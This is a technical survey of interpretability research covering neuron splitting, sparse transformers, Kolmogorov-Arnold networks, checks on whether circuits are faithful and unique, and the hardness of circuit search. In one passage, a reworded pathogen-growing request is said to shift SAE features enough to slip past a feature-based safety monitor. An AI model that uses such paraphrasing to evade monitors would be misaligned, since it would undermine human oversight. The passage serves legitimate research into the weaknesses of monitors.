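Gao and colleagues got better models by adding neurons without adding nonzero weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in smaller networks, where they could see which features shared neurons.

One method trains an ordinary MLP, then splits each hidden neuron into, say, two. Each new neuron receives half of the original's inputs, with the same weights. Both keep the original's output weights, so the network now has slightly more weights than before. The method removes the smallest ones to restore the original number, then continues training.

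The clearest test was a formula that is true if any of eight ANDs is true, where each AND has four inputs and no two share an input. The starting network had eight neurons. After further training, the accuracies were:

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not split | 8 | 78.7% |
| Inputs split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Inputs of each AND kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

A short calculation shows why splitting reduces interference. Suppose each neuron becomes α neurons, so that a new neuron receives any given input with probability 1/α. Two ANDs with k inputs each can collide in it only if it receives all 2k inputs, which has a probability of about 1/α²ᵏ. There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of

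α²ᵏ⁻¹

With α = 2 and k = 4, that is a factor of 128.

Random splitting can also separate the inputs of an AND. By a rough calculation, only a little over half the ANDs in this network still have a neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which may be why the random split does worse. In wider networks, an AND is more likely to keep at least one such neuron.

Kong and colleagues found that splitting neurons also improved image classification. On one task with 100 classes, splitting each neuron in a 32-neuron classifier into four made it as accurate as an ordinary classifier with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The gains shrank as classifiers became wider, unless the number of classes also grew, which fits the idea that splitting helps by relieving a shortage of neurons. On images, grouping inputs by apparent features worked no better than grouping them randomly, probably because the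 grouping method didn't find the real features.

The networks became more accurate, and their neurons' weights overlapped less. The researchers didn't test whether people could understand the image classifiers any better, and they haven't tried the method on transformers. Still, the results fit Adler and Shavit's bound, which implies that very sparse weights may require a wider network.

### The cost of sparse training

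Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying such blocks, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so they don't form dense blocks. The training procedure also calculates updates for all the weights, including the many that it then sets back to zero. Many neurons become permanently inactive, which wastes more of the training computation.

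The researchers struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect this method to produce a leading model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that the method may be worth its "terrible cost" because it guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights, which are connections that exist only as a side effect of features sharing neurons.

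Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention and MLP block, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. The loss penalises inaccurate conversions. It also penalises differences between the dense model's final predictions and those of mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other.

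They tested the bridges by editing the dense model's activations. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represented the type of quotation mark, calculated the change that would turn a double quote into a single one, and sent this change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel so that a line beginning with "return" looked like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

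Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. A successful edit shows that the two models have a matching direction for one property, but they could still compute that property differently. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too much compute.

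### Networks with a curve on every connection

A sparse transformer may be readable, but its circuits still consist of weights and neurons. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are meant to be closer to formulas from the start. In place of an MLP's weights and fixed nonlinear functions, a KAN has a learned function of one variable on every connection, and its nodes only add:

yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

where φⱼᵢ is the function on the connection from input i to node j.

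The idea comes from a theorem of the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. So addition is the only operation that has to combine variables. Multiplication, for example, needs only sums and squares:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

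A KAN can compute this with two hidden nodes, one for x + y and the other for x² + y².

Researchers long considered the theorem useless for machine learning because the one-variable functions it requires can be irregular, even fractal. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed using smooth functions and allowing more layers than the theorem does. They expected this to work because many functions in science are smooth and have a simple structure. Each learned function is a fixed curve plus a spline, which is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The grid size is the number of intervals the pieces cover. A larger grid allows more complicated curves but needs more numbers per connection, whereas an MLP needs only one.

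### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with data generated by

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

The user doesn't know this formula and starts with a KAN that has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 learned functions.

First, the KAN trains with a penalty that favours few active functions. The size |φ| of a function is its average absolute value over the data. The penalty for a layer is proportional to

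Σ |φ| − Σ p log p

where p is a function's share of the layer's total size. The second part is an entropy, which is low when a few functions do most of the work. If two functions each have size 0.5, the penalty is 1 + 0.69. If one has size 1 and the other 0, the sizes still add up to 1 but the entropy is zero. Penalising size alone would not distinguish these cases, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't make KANs sparse enough.

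The software then prunes the network by deleting any hidden node whose incoming functions, or outgoing functions, are all smaller than 0.01. Here that leaves one hidden node and three functions. When plotted, the function on x looks like a sine wave, the function on y like a parabola, and the function on the output like an exponential.

The user then replaces each curve with a formula, either by recognising it or by choosing from the software's suggestions. A curve may be a stretched or shifted version of a familiar function g, so the software fits

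c · g(ax + b) + d

and finds the four constants. A final round of training adjusts the constants of all three formulas together, until the error is as small as the computer's precision allows. The result is

1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x))

which is the original formula.

Doing the same with an MLP would be much harder. A ReLU network has to build a sine wave out of straight pieces from different neurons, and those neurons can also help form the parabola, so no single neuron would look like a sine. In the KAN, each curve depends on one quantity and belongs to one connection, so a person can plot and name each curve separately. The search for a formula also has to consider only functions of one variable at a time, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of possible formulas that makes symbolic regression impractical with many inputs.

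When no short formula exists, a KAN still provides curves to look at, whereas symbolic regression may return nothing useful. But the example is about as favourable as possible, because the data have no noise and the target consists of familiar functions joined in a way that a KAN with one hidden node can reproduce exactly.

Liu and colleagues also reported that KANs were more accurate than MLPs of the same size on small scientific problems, but this advantage doesn't extend to machine learning in general. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared the two with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation. MLPs did better on six of eight standard machine-learning datasets, and KANs on one. MLPs also did better on image tasks and on both audio datasets.

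### Accurate curves with no symbolic meaning

A KAN can fit its data well and still learn curves that don't correspond to any familiar function. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) gives the example of y = sin(x)/x. The example uses a type of KAN that can also multiply, so the network could learn sin(x) on one connection and 1/x on another. The trained KAN was accurate, but its curves looked nothing like these functions.

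The data can't rule this out. For any function g that is never zero,

[sin(x) · g(x)] · [1 / (x · g(x))] = sin(x)/x

If g is an irregular curve, neither factor is recognisable, but their product is still correct. This resembles the freedom to rotate activations between two weight tables. Putting a function on every connection removes only some kinds of freedom.

Bagrow and Bongard define a KAN's symbolic fidelity as the share of its active functions that a short expression from a chosen list can match closely. An expression s matches a function φ if

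‖φ − s‖ ≤ ε · (standard deviation of φ)

on the values that actually reach that connection, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The ordinary KAN in the example scored 0%. Adding more functions to the list can raise the score, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee a readable result, since many simple functions can combine into a cumbersome formula.

Their remedy, S2KAN, makes familiar functions available during training instead of trying to match them afterwards. Each connection has a menu that includes x, sin(x), 1/x and log|x|, along with the usual spline. Every item has a gate that can turn it off. During training the gates are random numbers between 0 and 1, which often land exactly on 0 or 1, and gradient descent adjusts how likely each gate is to be open. After training, each is simply on or off. The loss is

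½ log(mean squared error) + β k log(n) / 2n

where n is the number of data points, k is the expected number of open gates, with complexity weights for different terms, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 data points, β = 1 and a weight of one, an extra term adds about 0.0035 to the loss. It is therefore worth keeping only if it reduces the mean squared error by at least 0.7%.

On sin(x)/x, S2KAN found the expected functions and scored 100%. Bagrow and Bongard report that it generally has higher symbolic fidelity than an ordinary KAN on other problems too, often with a far smaller network and competitive accuracy on real data. When the menu has no suitable function, S2KAN can use the spline instead, which preserves the network's accuracy but leaves that connection without a formula.

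### Formulas that change with the settings

A scientist would also want the method to return the same formula when it is run again. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) found that the standard procedure often returns different formulas when the random seed or another setting changes slightly.

Turning learned curves into formulas is hard partly because different functions can look almost identical over a short range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, cos(x) and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003. A slight change in the learned curve can decide which fits better, even though at x = 3 the first is about −1 and the second is −3.5. The standard procedure also fits each curve separately. A small error in one formula changes the inputs to later ones, so a function that fits its own curve well may work badly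 in the whole network.

Sovrano and colleagues therefore choose each formula by its effect on the network's overall error. Their method starts with the connection that seems most important and tries each candidate function there. For every candidate, it trains the whole network briefly, records the error, and restores the earlier state. It then keeps the best candidate and moves on to the next connection.

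This takes much more computation. Trying K candidate functions on each of M connections, with τ training steps per trial, takes M · K · τ steps. For 15 connections, 20 candidates and 100 steps per trial, that is 30,000 steps. A faster version puts all the candidates behind gates during the original training, much as S2KAN does, and then tests only the few that remain.

Sovrano and colleagues compared the methods on standard symbolic-regression problems based on physics formulas, varying seeds, network widths and other settings. Testing candidates in the whole network generally gave more consistent formulas and, in the best case, reduced the median test error by 99.8%. The slower method usually performed better than the other. Neither method removes the ambiguity when two functions fit all the available data equally well.

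### An audit of 884,736 curves

Language models are a harder case, because their activations have no names like "distance" or "mass". Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, built a six-layer transformer of about ten million weights, with KAN layers in place of its MLP blocks. They trained it on short conversations with a chatbot that has the personality of a fish. Each KAN layer connects 384 inputs to 384 outputs through 147,456 functions, so the model has 884,736 in total.

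The researchers could reconstruct every one of these functions exactly from the weights. Only 0.4% were effectively inactive, and 87.8% were clearly nonlinear. To test whether the functions had simple formulas, they tried six types of formula, such as quadratic and cubic, on the 50 most active functions in each layer. For 93.3% of these 300 functions, one of the six explained more than 99% of the variation.

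This sounds like a great success for KANs, but it depended on the grid size. Alves and Vicente had used a grid of 2, so every function was a mixture of the same six basic curves and couldn't be very complicated. They trained further models with larger grids, giving some of them more training so that they could catch up:

| Grid size | Loss on new text | Active functions with a simple formula |
|---|---|---|
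| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |

The losses are fairly close, so poor training is unlikely to explain the drop. (With a grid of 20, the model never reached a comparable loss.) Most of the active functions were more complicated when the grid allowed it. Training made some difference, since only about 63% of the functions in an untrained model with a grid of 2 had a simple formula. The results for a grid of 2 were nearly the same in models trained on a different body of text.

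A close fit is also weak evidence that a formula is meaningful. Most of the fits were cubic polynomials, which can match almost any smooth curve over a short range. Even with a formula for every connection, each output of a layer would be a sum of 384 formulas.

The curves did help identify connections the model could do without. Removing the least active 20–25% raised the loss by less than 0.005. But a good method for pruning neurons from an ordinary MLP worked about as well. With 30% removed, the loss rose by 0.008 in the KAN and 0.011 in the MLP.

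Alves and Vicente also tested whether KANs make better language models. They trained models of about 14 million weights on a standard collection of roughly ten million words, with ten random seeds for each main design. One test measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Block | Loss on new text | Grammar test | Supplementary test |
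|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| KAN with Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| KAN with rational functions | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Plain MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

No design does best on every test. The rational KAN has a small but statistically reliable lead over the plain MLP on the grammar test, but the plain MLP comes first on the supplementary test. All the models scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge, so those scores do not show which is better.

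The KANs that kept up are also less suitable for extracting formulas. The rational version shares each learned function among a group of units, and the Chebyshev version keeps the large weight tables of an MLP and changes only the nonlinear function. The design in the audit, which has a separate spline on every connection, scored about 59% on a smaller version of the grammar test, compared with about 63% for the leading designs.

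A Chebyshev block also took 9.2 times as long as an MLP block on an Apple computer, although the two need almost the same amount of arithmetic. Existing software runs the MLP's operations much more efficiently, so better code might narrow the gap.

In larger models, KANs were also less accurate than MLPs. At 286 million weights, the better of two rational KANs needed 0.890 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 0.846 for a gated MLP after the same number of training steps. Each result comes from a single training run. The KAN improved with longer training, but Alves and Vicente did not train the MLP for longer to match.

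## Judging whether an extracted account is right

A circuit, a list of features or a formula can match a network closely and still misdescribe it. In Drori's experiments, for example, a search found circuits for a nonsense rule that the model had never learned. No single test catches every such error, but a reader can ask how a claimed account does on these six:

| Test | What to do | Sign of failure |
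|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep the account and ablate everything else, or put the formula in place of the part it describes | The behaviour gets much worse |
| Necessity | Ablate only the parts in the account | The behaviour survives, or ablating random parts does as much harm |
| Other ablations | Repeat both tests with zeros, means and activations from other inputs | The result depends on the replacement values |
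| New inputs | Reword the task, and try rare or unusual cases | The account and the network disagree |
| New seeds | Repeat the search with another random seed and another sample of data | The search returns different parts or a different formula |
| Unseen errors | Use the account to predict a mistake, then try that input | The network doesn't make the mistake |

The necessity test needs a control, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani also ablate a random set of parts, with the same number of each type as the circuit, and calculate

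necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / full accuracy

If accuracy is 90% in the full model, 70% after removing the random set and 25% after removing the circuit, necessity is (70 − 25) / 90 = 0.5. Some circuits fail this test. For example, removing the neuron circuit for completing a sentence with the right name did not change accuracy on that task.

A formula fitted only to a network's answers has no parts to ablate, so we can test it only on new inputs, on new seeds, and on whether it predicts the network's errors. A claim that one circuit is smaller than another also requires comparing the two at equal fidelity and, after pruning, including a finetuned control.

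An account is unlikely to predict an error by accident if the search that produced it never used that error. The bracket counter in the previous section passed this test. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a failed prediction in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a circuit that should make a model favour plural verbs in one sentence, but when they used it on another sentence, it made the model favour singular verbs.

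Faithfulness scores can also mislead on single examples, because they divide the circuit's effect by the full model's, which may be close to zero. If the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, although the shifts differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of their extreme scores to this problem rather than to bad circuits.

### Two circuits for one function

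An account can pass the sufficiency test without being the only one that does. Take a network with two on/off inputs and four neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

Its output is y = a + b + 3c − 4d, and it computes XOR by returning "yes" if y is above 0.75.

| Inputs | a | b | c | d | Full output | Only a and b | Only c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
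| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons a and b are sufficient, and so are c and d. Each pair still works if we fix the other pair at its averages instead of zero. But the pairs use different algorithms. Neurons a and b detect one input without the other, while c and d detect at least one input but not both. Removing either pair doesn't change any answer, so the necessity test shows that each circuit omits a second way the network computes the same answers.

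Choosing the neurons doesn't determine what they mean, either, because two different readings can fit all four inputs. If c counts as "on" at any value above 0 and d only at 1.5, then c is an OR, d is an AND, and XOR is "c and not d". If c counts as on only at 2 and d at any value above 0, then c is an AND, d is an OR, and XOR is "d and not c".

We can decide between the two readings by combining activations from different inputs, which researchers call an interchange intervention. With a and b removed, we take c from the input (1, 0) and d from (0, 0), so c is 1 and d is 0. The output should mean "yes" under the first reading and "no" under the second. It is 3, which means "yes", so the second reading is wrong.

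### How many explanations can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass such tests in small trained networks. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 readings in total.

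They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. An explanation had to predict the results of interchange interventions perfectly. This stricter test reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. They tried only two algorithms on this network and still found 159 ways of matching them to its neurons, including some for each algorithm.

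As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Some of these differences may be minor, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection.

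Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is to demand more of an explanation, for example that it cover all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. The adversarial removal of weight pieces, described in an earlier section, is a demanding test of this kind. The second is to prefer the smallest explanation, which seems less promising to them because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an explanation that uses an entirely different algorithm.

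The other reply is to accept several explanations as long as each one is useful. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. This is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but riskier for someone who wants to change the network. In the four-neuron example, a person who knew only about a and b might switch them off to stop the network from computing XOR, but the network would still compute it.

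It may also be possible to judge whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating this.

### Circuits that change with the input

Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether different searches find different ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits both preserve a model's performance on a task but share few connections.

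Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and it has to produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were. Their search deleted connections whose removal barely changed the model's output, and produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

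Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and used different connections, but connections found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one range also gave different circuits, so the search was probably choosing among redundant connections.

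Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly detected separate mechanisms. But on the copying task, the tests could have missed differences of about one to three percentage points in accuracy, and the researchers didn't look for specialisation inside a component.

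Their results also depended on how they defined the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections. They suggest keeping the connections selected in most runs to get a more stable description.

Rewording the task had a clearer effect in experiments by Wu and colleagues. They wrote 1,000 subject-verb agreement examples using different sentence templates and found a circuit for each example in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The researchers argue that it may be impossible to find a task's complete circuit, because the task can be worded in endless ways.

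The copying experiments show that low overlap alone doesn't prove that the model uses a different algorithm for each template. The failed attempt to control one sentence with another sentence's circuit is better evidence, but it is a single case.

Wu and colleagues also tested the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python code. Even with few connections, these models still used different circuits for different wordings of the same task. The circuits for different wordings overlapped more in sparser models, but overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same nodes for unrelated purposes.

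Better scoring can reduce some of the variation. The common form of integrated gradients changes the input in equal steps and gives the gradient at each step equal weight. Suppose m = v², and v stays at 0 for the first half of the steps, then rises steadily to 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 0.5, even though v raises m by 1. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much v changed at that step, which gives the correct score of 1. With this method, circuits found from different samples of the same data were at least as similar as before, and often more similar.

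### Measuring overlap

Studies usually report overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to find circuits for the same tasks. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. When the parts were neurons, the two methods' circuits overlapped even less (0.16).

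The way two circuits are compared can make them appear to match. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step of short proofs in the language Lean. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they took the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each circuit, the index was 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had picked among them in the order it listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

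They also compared groups of connections, which gave an index of 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. Even a high index may mean little without comparing it with chance. Two extractions from the same sparse model had an index of about 0.8, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

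### Proofs instead of samples

A circuit can match a network on every tested input and still fail on a slightly different one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs. With it, they try to prove that the circuit's output stays within a set amount of the network's on every input in a small region around known inputs.

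They compared circuits found this way with circuits tested only on samples. All the networks were small image models:

| Dataset | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Parts in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
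| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding a sampled circuit took less than a second. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by ablation, which sets the other parts to zeros or means, still worked for every value those parts could take on nearby inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

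In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to the SAEs and transcoders that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of language models. They first looked for paraphrases that changed which 20 features were most active. These are the Jaccard indices they found, averaged over layers:

| Model and stand-in | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rephrasing |
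|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means about five. In one example, a reworded request about growing a pathogen activated features for workplace culture instead of pathogens. A safety monitor that relied on these features would have let the request through.

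Next, they measured how far a stand-in's output can be from the output it should reproduce. For each layer, they built a region containing the activations for a sentence and its paraphrases. They searched for bad cases to get a lower limit on the largest difference in the region, and used the verifier to prove an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits were higher in later layers, so the stand-ins really were less accurate there. Retraining one SAE with the verifier's limits as part of its loss cut the proved upper limit by about 90%.

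Even after this retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay there. The SAE may not be the only cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If a model processes two sentences differently, a faithful list of features should change too. Each proof also covers only one layer, and the regions are still too small to link the proofs into one about the whole model.

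### Which searches are hard

Most circuit searches look for small circuits, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these senses with a network whose six parts output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means XOR. The network XORs all six outputs to get x₂.

| Circuit | What happens when parts are missing |
|---|---|
| All six parts | Removing part 1 breaks it, but removing part 6 doesn't |
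| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Removing either or both breaks it, but part 1 alone would do the same job |
| Part 1 | No smaller circuit exists |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at parts 1, 2 and 3. This cannot happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The four-neuron XOR network lacks this property: neurons a and b work by themselves, adding c breaks the circuit, and adding d as well repairs it. Hadad and colleagues prove that their tests can guarantee the property if the tests cover suitable regions of both inputs and ablation values.

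*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves how hard many such searches are for MLPs. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For NP-hard problems, which include the NP-complete ones, nobody knows a fast algorithm that always works, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

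| Question about an MLP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons give the same output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons give the same output on every input? | Believed harder still |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Do k of this input's values settle the output, whatever the others are? | NP-hard, even with one hidden layer |
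| Which circuit works on this input, and what is one neuron it can't lose? | Fast |
| Which neurons are active on all of these inputs and none of those? | Fast |

In rule extraction, if three input values are enough to determine the network's output, they form an exact rule with three conditions. Finding the shortest exact rule that covers a given input is hard in general.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't solve the problem because, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always get within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any percentage the user chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are only usually fast or usually right. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help in general either.

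Finding a working circuit and one neuron it can't lose is much easier. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, the output starts out right and is wrong once all are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron turns a right output into a wrong one. A search that repeatedly halves the range can find such a point among 4,096 neurons in 12 checks. The neurons left just before that removal form a working circuit, but thousands of them may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common search methods effectively solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

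These are worst-case results, so no fast algorithm is likely to work on every network, but trained networks may have patterns that make the search easier. Adler and colleagues could read logical formulas from the weights of their small networks because training had given matching inputs similar weights. Researchers can also translate the question about a small circuit for one input into SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that existing software often solves well in practice.

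Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks generally having such convenient structure, because existing methods so often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. But those failures may be partly due to the methods, so they don't show that a better search would fail too.
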